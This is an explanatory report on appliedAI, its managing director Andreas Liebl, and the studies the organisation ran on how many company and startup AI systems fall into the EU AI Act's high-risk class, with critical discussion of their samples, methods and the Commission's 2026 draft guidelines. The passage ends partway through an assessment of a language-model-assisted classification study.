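# Andreas Liebl and appliedAI on Implementing the EU AI Act in German Startups and Companies

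## Andreas Liebl, appliedAI and the rules of the AI Act

Andreas Liebl is the managing director of appliedAI, a Munich organisation that helps companies and public bodies adopt artificial intelligence. He and his colleagues have tried to quantify how many real AI systems fall under the strict rules of the EU's AI Act and what those rules will mean for the companies that build and use them. Lawmakers had only estimated the answers. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024 and sets duties for AI according to risk.

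Liebl co-wrote appliedAI's 2022 survey of startups and investors and its 2023 classification of 106 company AI systems. Staff of appliedAI's non-profit institute wrote the later studies, and Liebl is not among their authors.

### Liebl's career

Liebl holds an engineering diploma and earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich. For his thesis he followed 120 startups over a year, according to Knowledge4Innovation's short biography *Andreas Liebl*. According to Rise of AI's *Dr. Andreas Liebl*, he worked at the consultancy McKinsey for five years and founded two startups before he joined UnternehmerTUM, the innovation and startup centre linked to the university. There he became a managing director and took charge of appliedAI, which UnternehmerTUM launched in 2017 with partners such as Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

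He has also advised on policy. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's profile describes him as a member of the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative on the responsible use of AI, and appliedAI lists him as a member of the Partnership's expert group on innovation and commercialisation. Neither description is dated, so it is unclear whether he held these positions in 2026.

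His posts at appliedAI are easier to confirm. In mid-2026 he was managing director of both the company and the non-profit institute. Frauke Goll, his fellow managing director at the institute, left that post on 1 April 2026. Moritz Gräter, his fellow managing director at the company, signed its accounts with him in May 2026, but the company's lobby register entry of 23 July names only Liebl and the finance director as authorised representatives.

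### A company and a non-profit institute

Until 2022 appliedAI was a business unit of UnternehmerTUM. That summer the owners turned it into two legally separate organisations.

The appliedAI Initiative GmbH is the commercial company and earns its money mainly by advising businesses on AI. UnternehmerTUM and IPAI Management GmbH, a company connected with the AI innovation park in Heilbronn, each own half. UnternehmerTUM contributed the business unit, which a valuation report put at €25 million, and IPAI Management contributed €25 million in cash. These figures come from REVISA Andresen's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses und des Lageberichts*, the auditor's report on the company's 2025 accounts. In 2025 the company had an average of 83 employees, and its revenue rose by 15% to €10.1 million. It still lost €2.9 million, down from €8.8 million the year before.

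The appliedAI Institute for Europe gGmbH is a non-profit wholly owned by the company. Its statutes commit it to training, public events and freely available material on AI, expressly including tools that help with AI Act compliance. In 2025 it received €5.5 million in donations and €1.1 million from public funding programmes, according to REVISA Andresen's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2025*. The accounts do not identify the donors, though the Institute's profile of Liebl names the KI-Stiftung Heilbronn, a non-profit AI foundation, as its supporter. The Institute employed an average of 35 people and bought services such as personnel, finance and marketing from its parent company.

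Both organisations receive public money, much of it from the Bavarian ministry for digital affairs. The ministry funds the Institute's Bavarian AI Act Accelerator, which helps smaller companies, startups and public bodies comply with the Act. It also supports KI Transfer Plus, through which the company helps mid-sized firms introduce AI. It is unclear how much the company received. In Lobbyregister's *appliedAI Initiative GmbH* (2026), the company declared about €3.6 million from the ministry for 2025, but the audited accounts show only €0.9 million in grants for that year, and neither document explains the difference.

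### What appliedAI stands to gain

appliedAI sells help with the rules that it studies. On its website appliedAI asks prospective customers which of their AI systems are high-risk and how they can comply cheaply, invites them to get in touch, and links to its own 2023 classification study as related reading. The company's managing directors, Liebl among them, told shareholders in the 2025 management report that the phased introduction of the AI Act was one of the forces behind growing demand for AI consulting. They described advice on responsible AI, from training to company-wide governance, as a growth area. It would be wrong to make too much of this, since the same report puts far more weight on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. But for a company that has yet to break even, every source of demand counts.

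appliedAI's clients also have a stake in the rules, because they must obey the Act and benefit from narrow definitions and late deadlines. They include some of the largest businesses in Germany. TECH's *Andreas Liebl*, a conference profile from June 2026, puts appliedAI's reach at more than half of the companies in the DAX, the country's leading share index.

appliedAI's lobbying on the AI Act runs through its non-profit subsidiary, the Institute. The Institute has declared the Act as one of its subjects in the public register of organisations that try to influence legislation, which is kept by the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2026) lists three papers that the Institute sent to members of parliament between March and July 2025, one of which also went to the federal ministries of finance, digital affairs, research and economic affairs. The company has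 its own entry as a consultancy, with Liebl as its only named lobbyist. It reports spending at most €10,000 a year on lobbying and says that it is not seeking to change any specific law.

These interests partly conflict. Consulting income and project grants grow when companies find the Act far-reaching and hard to understand, while the clients would prefer less regulation. A finding that many systems are high-risk or impossible to classify serves both interests, because it helps sell advice and supports the case for clearer or lighter rules. Such a finding may still be true, but a percentage from appliedAI deserves only as much trust as the sample and method behind it.

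### The Act's risk classes

Companies must work out the risk class of an AI system from its intended purpose. The same technology can fall into different classes depending on what a customer is meant to do with it.

Prohibited practices are at the top. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. High-risk systems come next and must meet strict requirements before companies may sell them. Below these are systems with transparency obligations. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and providers must mark synthetic content as such. Everything else is low-risk and largely free of duties under the Act. The classes can overlap, since a high-risk system that interacts with people must also meet the transparency obligations.

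Most of the argument concerns the high-risk class, which a system can enter by either of two routes.

- **Annex I** is a list of EU product safety laws, covering goods such as medical devices, machinery and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and if the law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. AI in robot-assisted surgery is the Commission's example.
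- **Annex III** is a list of sensitive areas of use, including education, employment, credit, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Software that sorts job applications belongs here, as does software that scores exams or loan applicants. There is an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task, but it never covers systems that profile people.

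The list of product safety laws was still Annex II in the drafts that appliedAI studied in 2022 and 2023, but Annex III already had its final number.

Classification can be unclear under both routes. Whether factory software is a safety component depends on what happens when it fails, and whether a hiring tool performs only a narrow procedural task depends on how recruiters use its output. A short product description is often not enough to answer either question.

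### Who carries the duties

A company's burden also depends on its role. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, called the "user" in early drafts, uses the system professionally. For high-risk systems, the provider has most of the duties. It has to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and complete a conformity assessment before sale. In that assessment, the provider itself or an outside body checks that the system meets the requirements. Deployers have fewer duties, which include following the provider's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

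The distinction matters for startups because a startup that sells an AI product is normally its provider, whereas a large manufacturer that buys its AI from others is mainly a deployer. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's later study of German startups, *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, assumes that most AI startups are likely to be providers.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI), which can serve many different tasks. Examples include the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which negotiators in 2023 usually called "foundation models". The Commission's original proposal had no chapter on them; the Council and the Parliament added one. The GPAI rules apply to the model, while the risk classes apply to the system that someone builds with it. If a startup turns a language model into a tool for ranking job applicants, the model's developer must comply with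 the GPAI rules, and the startup must comply with the rules for high-risk systems.

### The Commission's estimate of 5 to 15%

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated in its impact assessment that only 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. This estimate was politically important because it implied that the heavy duties would fall on a small minority of systems and that most companies would hardly notice the law. appliedAI has compared its own findings with this range ever since, and the Institute's startup study concludes that the range does not hold for German AI startups.

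The Commission's figure was a forecast based on a draft that the Council and the Parliament later changed. It also refers to AI applications in general, not to those of startups or large companies, which may well work on riskier problems than average. If a company offers ten AI systems and one is high-risk, only a tenth of its applications are high-risk, but the whole company is included in a count of companies with at least one high-risk system. The share of startups with a high-risk system can therefore exceed 15% even if the share of high-risk applications does not. A higher figure from appliedAI refutes the Commission's only if both measure the same thing.

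### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties that appliedAI studied do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2027. The EU postponed both dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on it on 7 May 2026.

That agreement is now law, as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Sources give different dates for its adoption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by the Parliament's research service in October 2026, gives 29 May. But the Parliament announced its own approval only on 16 June, in its press release *AI Act* (2026), and the Council gave final approval at the end of that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). June is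 therefore more plausible. The application dates are not in dispute.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, governance, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency obligations; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
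| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

A startup that sells recruitment software thus gained sixteen months, and a maker of AI-based medical devices gained twelve. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, which spares it much guesswork. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver such standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

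Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, doubts that more time solves the problem, objecting that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". The Institute likewise found that the provisional agreement moved the dates but left the substance of the classification rules unchanged. The Omnibus gives companies longer to prepare but should not much change which of their systems are high-risk, so appliedAI's figures should still largely apply.

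Germany has been slow to set up enforcement. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the responsible authorities and lay down rules on penalties. Germany missed the deadline because its governing coalition had collapsed in late 2024, according to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. A ministry draft followed in September 2025, with the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecoms and energy networks, as the central authority. The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026. The Lobbyregister recorded no later step as of 1 July 2026, and the bill's later progress is unconfirmed. The delay does not release companies from their duties under the AI Act, which bind them directly because it is an EU regulation. The German law mainly determines which authority they will deal with.

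## How appliedAI sorted 106 company AI systems by risk

While the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, Liebl and Till Klein, appliedAI's head of trustworthy AI, tried to sort 106 AI systems that companies were already using into its risk classes. They published the results in March 2023 as *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. They rated 19 systems as high-risk and 44 as low-risk, and found one that might be prohibited. They could not decide how to classify the other 42.

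### The sample and the four questions

The systems came from a public library of AI use cases that appliedAI had built for a project of the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs. Each entry briefly describes a business problem and the AI system a company used to solve it. appliedAI had started the library before the Commission proposed the Act, so it did not pick the cases to make a point about the law. The cases cover ten company functions, with 8 to 14 systems in each.

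Liebl and Klein asked up to four questions about each system: whether it is an AI system as the Act defines the term, whether it falls within the Act's scope, whether it is prohibited and, if not, whether it is high-risk. They classed the remaining systems as low-risk and did not treat transparency obligations as a separate class. appliedAI had developed the questions in a working group with several partner companies, so firms with a stake in the answers helped design the test. Two outside lawyers commented on the study, and Liebl and Klein also discussed it with staff of the Commission and the Parliament.

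The AI Act was not yet final, so Liebl and Klein worked with the Commission's proposal of April 2021, amendments proposed in the Parliament in April 2022 and the Council's position of November 2022. They rated the systems mainly against the Commission's text and noted where a later draft would change the rating. Relying on the earliest text made the law look less clear than it was becoming. For example, they rated a tool that searches company networks for security gaps as unclear, although the Council's text would have made it low-risk.

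### The results by company function

| Function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk | Possibly prohibited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Customer service | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| IT and security | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Legal | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Logistics and supply chain | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Research and development | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
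| Production | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Purchasing | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| **Total** | **19** | **42** | **44** | **1** | **106** |

Between 18% and 58% of the sample is high-risk, depending on how many of the unclear systems turn out to be high-risk.

Human resources had by far the highest share of high-risk systems because Annex III lists recruitment and the evaluation of workers. The car rental comparison site Happycar, for instance, used a plainly high-risk system. It asked applicants for a one-minute video, and software by the company Retorio used it to draw up a personality profile. Accounting was the hardest function to classify. Much of its AI looks for fraud or errors that companies must prevent by law, and five of its seven unclear cases depended on the rules for law enforcement.

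Human resources also accounts for almost half of the high-risk systems. Without it, 10 of 96 systems are high-risk, or about 10%, within the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15%. Even the lower figure of 18% therefore depends heavily on how many recruitment tools the library happened to include.

Of the 42 unclear cases, 35 came from four parts of the law: law enforcement (13), product safety (12), critical infrastructure (5) and employment (5). The final Act resolved some of these doubts. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission addressed many of the others in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, so details may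 still change.

### Law enforcement: fraud detection at banks

Annex III covers AI used by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf. Liebl and Klein could not tell whether a bank that is legally required to look for money laundering does so "on behalf of" the authorities. They also asked whether national or European law defines a criminal offence, and when a document counts as evidence.

appliedAI rated two similar systems inconsistently. It rated software by Hawk:AI, which flags suspicious payments for compliance staff at Danske Bank, as high-risk. But it rated a tool by the company Fraugster as unclear because the tool's user might only be fulfilling a legal duty. The same is true of Danske Bank, so the two systems should have had the same rating.

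In its draft, the European Commission sides with the companies. A private company acts on behalf of an authority only if the authority delegates a task to it or asks for its support in specific cases. A company that acts voluntarily, or to comply with the law, acts on its own behalf. For example, the Commission says an accounting firm's use of AI to detect money laundering is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading. On this reading, neither fraud tool is high-risk under that heading. Nor are Electrolux's automated checks of travel expenses or a Deloitte tool that helps auditors identify risks, both of which Liebl and Klein had classified as unclear for the same reason.

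The Commission also treats "criminal offence" as a concept of EU law and excludes administrative offences, so how national law labels an offence does not decide whether it counts. What counts as evidence matters much less for companies, since the rule does not cover a private party preparing its own lawsuit.

### Employment: a recipe chatbot and a call centre

AI that allocates tasks on the basis of "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" is high-risk under Annex III. Liebl and Klein wondered what counts as a task. One of their unclear cases is KiM, a chatbot from the food brand Maggi that suggests dishes from a collection of 2,500 recipes, based on what users like and have at home. It can also explain how to peel a pineapple. They acknowledged that KiM was mainly for customers, but because it gives people instructions that fit their preferences, they could not rule out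 that it "allocates tasks".

The doubt about KiM was always weak, because even the 2021 draft listed the rule under employment. Liebl and Klein concluded later in the study that a cooking chatbot for private use is probably not high-risk, but they still counted KiM among the 42. The European Commission's draft removes any remaining doubt by tying the rule to the management of people at work, including the self-employed. Maggi only has to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

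The telecoms company Swisscom uses AI to send each caller to the agent who performs best on that type of call, which cut the average handling time by 3%. The Commission's draft counts performance ratings and response times as personal characteristics, but not availability, location or a required professional licence. Software that matched callers and agents only by such neutral criteria would not be high-risk. Swisscom's seems to rank agents by performance, so it is probably high-risk. The Commission gives the similar example of a law firm's software that assigns client matters by associates' billing hours and response times.

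### Critical infrastructure: cybersecurity and delivery vans

AI is also high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running roads, digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In 2023 it was unclear whether Germany's definition of critical infrastructure or a European one applied. The final Act refers to an EU directive on critical entities. The European Commission interprets this to mean that the rule applies only if a member state has formally identified the operator as critical.

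The final Act also clarifies that a component intended solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component of critical infrastructure. This settles two unclear cases, a commodities trader's security software and a consultancy's. It overturns one of the 19 high-risk ratings, for a tool that detects cyberattacks at the Energy Saving Trust, an energy-efficiency organisation.

Some systems remain hard to classify under the Commission's draft. Amazon installed cameras in its delivery vans that watch both the road and the driver, warn of dangerous driving and upload footage for Amazon to review. Liebl and Klein asked whether the cameras were a safety component in the management of road traffic. Under the draft they are probably not, since that rule is about road authorities and the operators of intelligent transport systems. The employment rules are a more obvious fit, because the cameras monitor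 workers. But the Commission excludes monitoring that serves safety alone, so the classification depends on whether Amazon also uses the footage to judge its drivers' performance.

### Safety components: a seat bracket without AI

The carmaker GM used AI-based design software to develop a seat bracket, the part that holds seats and seat belts in place. GM chose one of the more than 150 versions the software proposed, a single piece of steel that is 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the old eight-part bracket. People could die if the bracket is too weak, but it contains no AI, so Liebl and Klein left the case open. Under the European Commission's draft on Annex I, a safety component must be part of the regulated product or at least be intended to become part of it. GM's design software never becomes part of the car, so it is not high-risk on this ground.

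Predictive maintenance is harder to classify. One system in the sample uses trackside cameras to detect damage on passing freight trains. The cameras are not part of the train, but undetected damage could be dangerous. The Commission lists detecting worn parts as an example of a safety function. But its examples for critical infrastructure exclude predictive maintenance of roads and gas pipelines, partly because other safeguards continue to work. These examples are hard to reconcile, and the draft leaves unclear where the railway ends and the camera system begins.

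Liebl and Klein also asked whether AI is still a safety component if another system steps in when it fails. The Commission tells companies to take such backups into account for critical infrastructure, but gives no equivalent rule for products under Annex I. For those products, AI that only saves energy can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The Commission's example is software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient but could cause an explosion if it malfunctions. Liebl and Klein had a similar case, an AI system that reduces energy consumption at one of Linde's gas processing plants. Classifying that system requires knowing how the plant might fail.

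### What the 58% is worth

The upper figure assumes that every unclear system is high-risk, which Liebl and Klein did not expect. After discussions with the EU institutions, they wrote that most of the unclear systems could end up in the lower-risk class.

A rough recount supports them, assuming all 13 law enforcement cases turn out as the Commission's draft suggests. It also removes the three cybersecurity tools, Danske Bank's fraud detection, the recipe chatbot and the design software, and counts Swisscom's call routing as high-risk. The result is 18 high-risk systems and 24 unclear ones, so between 17 and 40% are high-risk. This doesn't replace rating all 106 systems again, but it suggests that 58% is much too high an estimate of what the law covers.

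Liebl and Klein acknowledged that thin descriptions also caused some of the doubt, and that more detail might have reduced the number of unclear cases. One of their high-risk entries describes two unrelated systems as one: a financial firm's voice recognition for callers and the website search of the e-commerce platform Magento.

The sample is also not representative, as appliedAI acknowledged. It leaves out AI for particular industries, such as medicine and car-making, and includes systems from outside Europe. About ten library entries per function cannot show how often companies use each kind of system, so Liebl went too far when he wrote in his foreword that the cases gave a good overview of what the Act would mean for millions of companies.

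The better argument for taking the 58% seriously is appliedAI's assumption that companies would treat a doubtful system as high-risk, or avoid it altogether, for fear of mistakes and penalties. Vendors had told appliedAI that customers were already very reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk. It also cited a survey by the industry association Bitkom in which 49% of companies named legal uncertainty as an obstacle to using AI.

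appliedAI compared the share of high-risk systems in each function with companies' interest in using AI there. If all unclear cases count as high-risk, only marketing and purchasing still combine strong interest with mostly low-risk systems. appliedAI noted that the 50% dividing line was hypothetical.

This kind of caution is plausible, but remarks from vendors and a general survey are weak evidence for it. If the caution is real, the 58% indicates the share of projects the law might discourage, but still not the share it regulates.

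### The Article 6(3) exemption

Liebl and Klein could not take account of the exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, because lawmakers added it only later, as Article 6(3). A system qualifies for this exemption if it does no more than one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a finished promotion report.
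- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares an assessment, for example by looking up the legal provisions that are relevant to a benefits claim.

The exemption covers neither profiling nor systems that are high-risk under Annex I. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, and the authorities supervise them. The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring a human to be involved, or by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts that together shape a decision.

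The effect on human resources systems is mixed. Retorio's system is still high-risk because it profiles people's personalities. A recruitment chatbot may avoid that classification if it only arranges interviews or confirms that an application has arrived, but not if it scores applicants.

### From 106 systems to 641

The ratings are in the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), a free online collection where companies can look up systems similar to their own. In September 2024 the Institute added 535 systems that Hauer and colleagues (2023) had classified at the University of Kaiserslautern, bringing the total to 641. They had taken their cases from a map of AI applications in Germany maintained by a national AI platform and, like appliedAI, had worked with a draft of the law.

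Across the whole database, almost 30% of systems are high-risk and about 10% are unclear. Of appliedAI's 106 systems, 42 are unclear. Subtracting appliedAI's results from the totals implies that Hauer and colleagues rated roughly 30% of their systems as high-risk and around 4% as unclear.

Both teams finished their ratings before April 2023, so the law had not become any clearer in the meantime. The teams rated different samples. In the combined database, 147 systems relate to product safety law and 75 to Annex III. Most of the 147 come from the Kaiserslautern team, and many are medical devices, for which product law may give a clearer answer. The Institute warns that the number of medical devices may not be typical of the EU. It also repeats the older caveat that the data leave out industries such as medicine, which can only be true of appliedAI's own 106 cases.

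The appliedAI Institute for Europe states on the database's web page that the ratings do not reflect the exemption in Article 6(3). The resulting error is limited because the exemption could change the class of at most the 75 systems that relate to Annex III, or 12% of the total. But a company that finds a system similar to its own in the database should not simply copy the rating.

### How practitioners classify their own systems

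Both teams rated other people's systems from written descriptions. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) instead studied people who knew the systems. They turned the final Act, including Article 6(3), into an online questionnaire and tested it with 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. All three are affiliated with Siemens, but they do not name the company they studied.

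They first watched 11 employees each classify one of their own AI projects. Ten later answered a questionnaire, and only half of those agreed that they felt confident using the tool without help. Another 67 employees then used it alone while the software logged their clicks. Of these, 21 reported difficulties with particular questions, and nine of the 21 mentioned the question of whether EU product law applies and requires an outside body to check the product. In the observed sessions, "safety component" was among the terms that caused the most trouble, partly because the AI Act and other EU laws define it differently.

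Better information about a system therefore does not remove all the doubt that Liebl and Klein found. But the figures are not directly comparable, because Schnitzer and colleagues counted people who struggled with a question, many of whom may still have answered correctly. They saw some participants misclassify their systems but did not report how often. Their participants also came from one industrial company, which may explain why they struggled more with product law than with law enforcement.

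The logs also show that participants opened definitions and examples most often. Only 9% clicked on an expert's contact details, although many said they valued having an expert to contact. The authors recommended an official catalogue of classified examples. They had collected their data before February 2025, more than a year before the Commission published its draft guidelines, which contain many such examples.

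## What the Act means for startups: a survey and a classification

Three months before publishing their classification of 106 company systems, Liebl and Klein asked startups and investors what they expected from the AI Act. They reported the answers in appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022). They surveyed 113 startups in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden in October and November 2022, and 15 venture capital firms answered a separate questionnaire shortly afterwards. The Act was still a draft, so both groups were predicting its effects without knowing its final text.

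appliedAI ran the survey with AI associations from the six countries and three startup centres, including UnternehmerTUM. It did not explain how it selected the startups, and those that worried about regulation had more reason to reply. appliedAI acknowledged that it had reached only part of the sector. It cited an estimate of 1,600 AI startups in Europe in 2019, of which 113 would be about 7%.

### How startups rated their own products

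Each startup placed its flagship product in one of the Act's risk classes, using the draft's Annexes II and III as a guide. appliedAI reported that 33 to 50% of the products were classed as high-risk. The upper figure seems to include startups that were unsure. Both figures are well above the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15%, which appliedAI concluded was wrong.

Each startup rated a single product, so the result is roughly a share of applications, which is what the Commission had estimated. The ratings are less reliable. About a third of the startups had not looked into the Act before the survey, and appliedAI said it did not know how well the respondents understood the rules. Even Liebl and Klein could not classify 42 of their 106 systems a few months later, so a founder filling in a questionnaire could easily misclassify a product.

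Another 45% considered their product general-purpose AI. The questionnaire's very broad definition covered any system with "generally applicable functions" such as image recognition or translation, so a startup selling image recognition to several industries could reasonably have said yes. The final Act's rules for general-purpose AI apply only to the underlying model, so the 45% is a poor estimate of how many startups must follow them today.

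### Slower development and thoughts of leaving

Of the startups surveyed, 51% expected the obligations to slow development at their own company, and about 16% expected a positive effect. appliedAI reports in the body of the survey that around 12% were considering moving their AI work out of the EU or giving up AI, but gives this share as 16% in the summary. The figure for positive effects may have been copied there by mistake. The 12% figure, which amounts to about 14 startups, is safer to use.

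The wording of the question probably made the answers more negative. The option labelled "neutral" stated that the costs of compliance outweighed the benefits, so a startup that expected costs and benefits to balance had no suitable answer. Startups could also choose several options. appliedAI counted 142 answers but did not make clear whether its percentages refer to answers or to startups.

The startups found data governance and risk management the hardest of the high-risk requirements. They were less worried about keeping records, writing technical documentation and providing for human oversight. appliedAI argued that large manufacturers would cope more easily because many already have a quality management system, a set of documented procedures that the Act requires of high-risk providers.

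### What compliance might cost

Only 63 startups answered the question about compliance costs. Half of them expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000, and almost 20% expected to pay more. A French startup with four employees replied that it could not estimate the cost.

appliedAI showed the startups the EU's own estimates just before asking for theirs, so these answers are not independent evidence. For a company with 50 employees and one high-risk product, the questionnaire gave €193,000 to €330,050 if the company still needed a quality management system, and €159,000 to €202,000 if it already had one. Together, these estimates span almost exactly the range that half of the startups then chose. Some startups may have calculated a similar figure themselves, but the survey can't show how many.

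The appliedAI Institute for Europe later used a figure of €216,000 to €319,000 for the first year, again for one product and a company with 50 employees. It took the figure from a 2021 study commissioned to support the EU's impact assessment. A startup with five employees may face different costs. Neither appliedAI nor the Institute has published figures on what startups have actually spent.

One healthcare startup was developing a system to warn intensive care staff of dangerous pressure in a patient's brain. Under existing medical device law, certification by an outside body would cost it €300,000 to €400,000, after a wait of about twelve months. The startup could not estimate what the AI Act would add, but it was seriously considering giving up high-risk work and concentrating on its AI for music and other creative arts. The Act could be enough to change a startup's plans, although most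 of the costs this one could estimate came from another law.

### What investors expected

appliedAI reports that 73% of the venture capital firms, or 11 of 15, expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive. If two of those 11 had answered differently, the share would have been 60%. The firms also expected high-risk startups to become less attractive investments, and one German investor thought such startups might get no funding at all.

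Only 60% of the investment firms had looked into the Act before, and only superficially. They also read in the questionnaire that about 38% of startups expected to be high-risk and another 17% thought they might be. These figures are higher than the 33 to 50% that appliedAI later published, probably because it was still collecting answers from startups. Investors who had just read that more than half of all AI startups might face strict rules were more likely to predict trouble.

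One investor said it had already moved its first major high-risk startup from the EU to the United States because of the risk of such regulation. This comment carries more weight than the percentages because it describes something the investor had done.

### The German AI Startup Landscape

Following startups over time would test these fears better. appliedAI has published a list of German AI startups every year since 2018, and its non-profit institute now produces the list. Liebl led appliedAI when it published the early editions and now manages the institute, but the contact for the 2024 edition is Philip Hutchinson, a strategist at the institute.

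To be listed, a startup must:

- be a registered company with its headquarters in Germany;
- be less than ten years old, or have switched its core business to AI within the past ten years;
- have at least two full-time positions, one of them filled by someone with AI skills;
- rely on AI for its core business or use it to a significant extent;
- make a credible impression, for example through a professional website and a convincing business model.

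Startups can apply, and the Institute also searches for candidates and accepts nominations from its partners. Its experts draw up a shortlist, which a jury then rates. In 2025 the jury consisted of Deutsche Telekom, NVIDIA, Hitachi, UnternehmerTUM and eleven venture capital firms. The list therefore contains startups that have already made some progress and leaves out very young companies, which may find compliance hardest.

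The list included 247 startups in March 2020, according to UnternehmerTUM (2020), and 304 in 2022. It grew by 67% to 508 in 2023, partly because the Institute had changed its method, according to *AI Start-Ups in Germany* by the Bavarian research institute bidt. It then grew by about 35% a year, to 687 startups in 2024 and 935 in 2025. The number of startups working on generative AI grew faster. They made up a fifth of the list in 2024 and a third, or 316 companies, in 2025.

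The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *German AI Startup Landscape 2024* (2024) reports that 49% of the 41 startups that left the list between 2023 and 2024 had moved their headquarters abroad, almost all to the United States. That is about 20 companies, or 4% of the 2023 list. The following year 65 startups left, mostly because of bankruptcy, and only about three (5%) had moved abroad.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *German AI Startup Landscape (2025)* reports no negative effect of the Act on the founding of AI startups, although some respondents had feared an exodus. It adds that the data cannot rule out such an effect. This caution is justified because the high-risk duties did not yet apply, new companies take time to qualify for the list, and a startup can move part of its AI work abroad while keeping its headquarters in Germany.

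### How the Institute classified 628 startups

The 2024 list was also the starting point for *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's 2026 study of how many startups fall into each risk class. Hutchinson wrote it with Akhil Deo, Shahrukh Azhar Ahsan and Till Klein, Liebl's co-author on the two earlier studies. They used the final text of the Act but finished before the Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026.

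The authors removed startups that had closed, been sold or moved abroad, and classified the rest in four steps:

1. An OpenAI language model searched the web for each startup's AI products and described them. It recorded details such as the intended purpose, the users, the data involved and whether the system was critical to safety. This produced 2,451 use cases for 628 startups, or about four per startup.
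2. Five language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, each assigned every use case to a risk class and gave reasons. Their instructions, written by AI experts and lawyers, set out the Act's criteria. The most common answer won, and in a tie the less strict class won.
3. Two people independently checked the models' answer. If both accepted it, it was final. Otherwise they discussed the case and could overrule the models.
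4. The authors assigned each startup to the class of its riskiest use case.

They could not classify 69 startups. One offered software that analyses batteries, which might be high-risk if it performs a safety function. Another tracked people's movements on video for sports clubs and medical clinics, but it was unclear from its public description whether the software could also identify individuals. The table shows the results for the other 559. The last column shows the results the models would have produced without the reviewers. It is calculated from the study's comparison of the models' answers with the final ones.

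| Risk class | Final result | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 (25.4%) | 197 (35.2%) |
| Transparency obligations | 147 (26.3%) | 142 (25.4%) |
| Low-risk | 270 (48.3%) | 220 (39.4%) |

The authors found no prohibited systems. High-risk startups were most common in health, transport and products that serve many industries, such as recruitment software.

The authors say they removed 69 of the 687 startups at the outset, which would leave 618, not the 628 they report. They may have confused the number removed with the number they could not classify, which was also 69. The difference is too small to affect the results much.

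### How reliable the classification is

The reviewers moved 55 of the 197 startups that the models had flagged as high-risk to other classes, 49 of them to low-risk. The models flagged so many partly because each startup was classified by its riskiest use case. If a model wrongly flags 3% of use cases, a startup with four harmless ones has about an 11% chance of being labelled high-risk.

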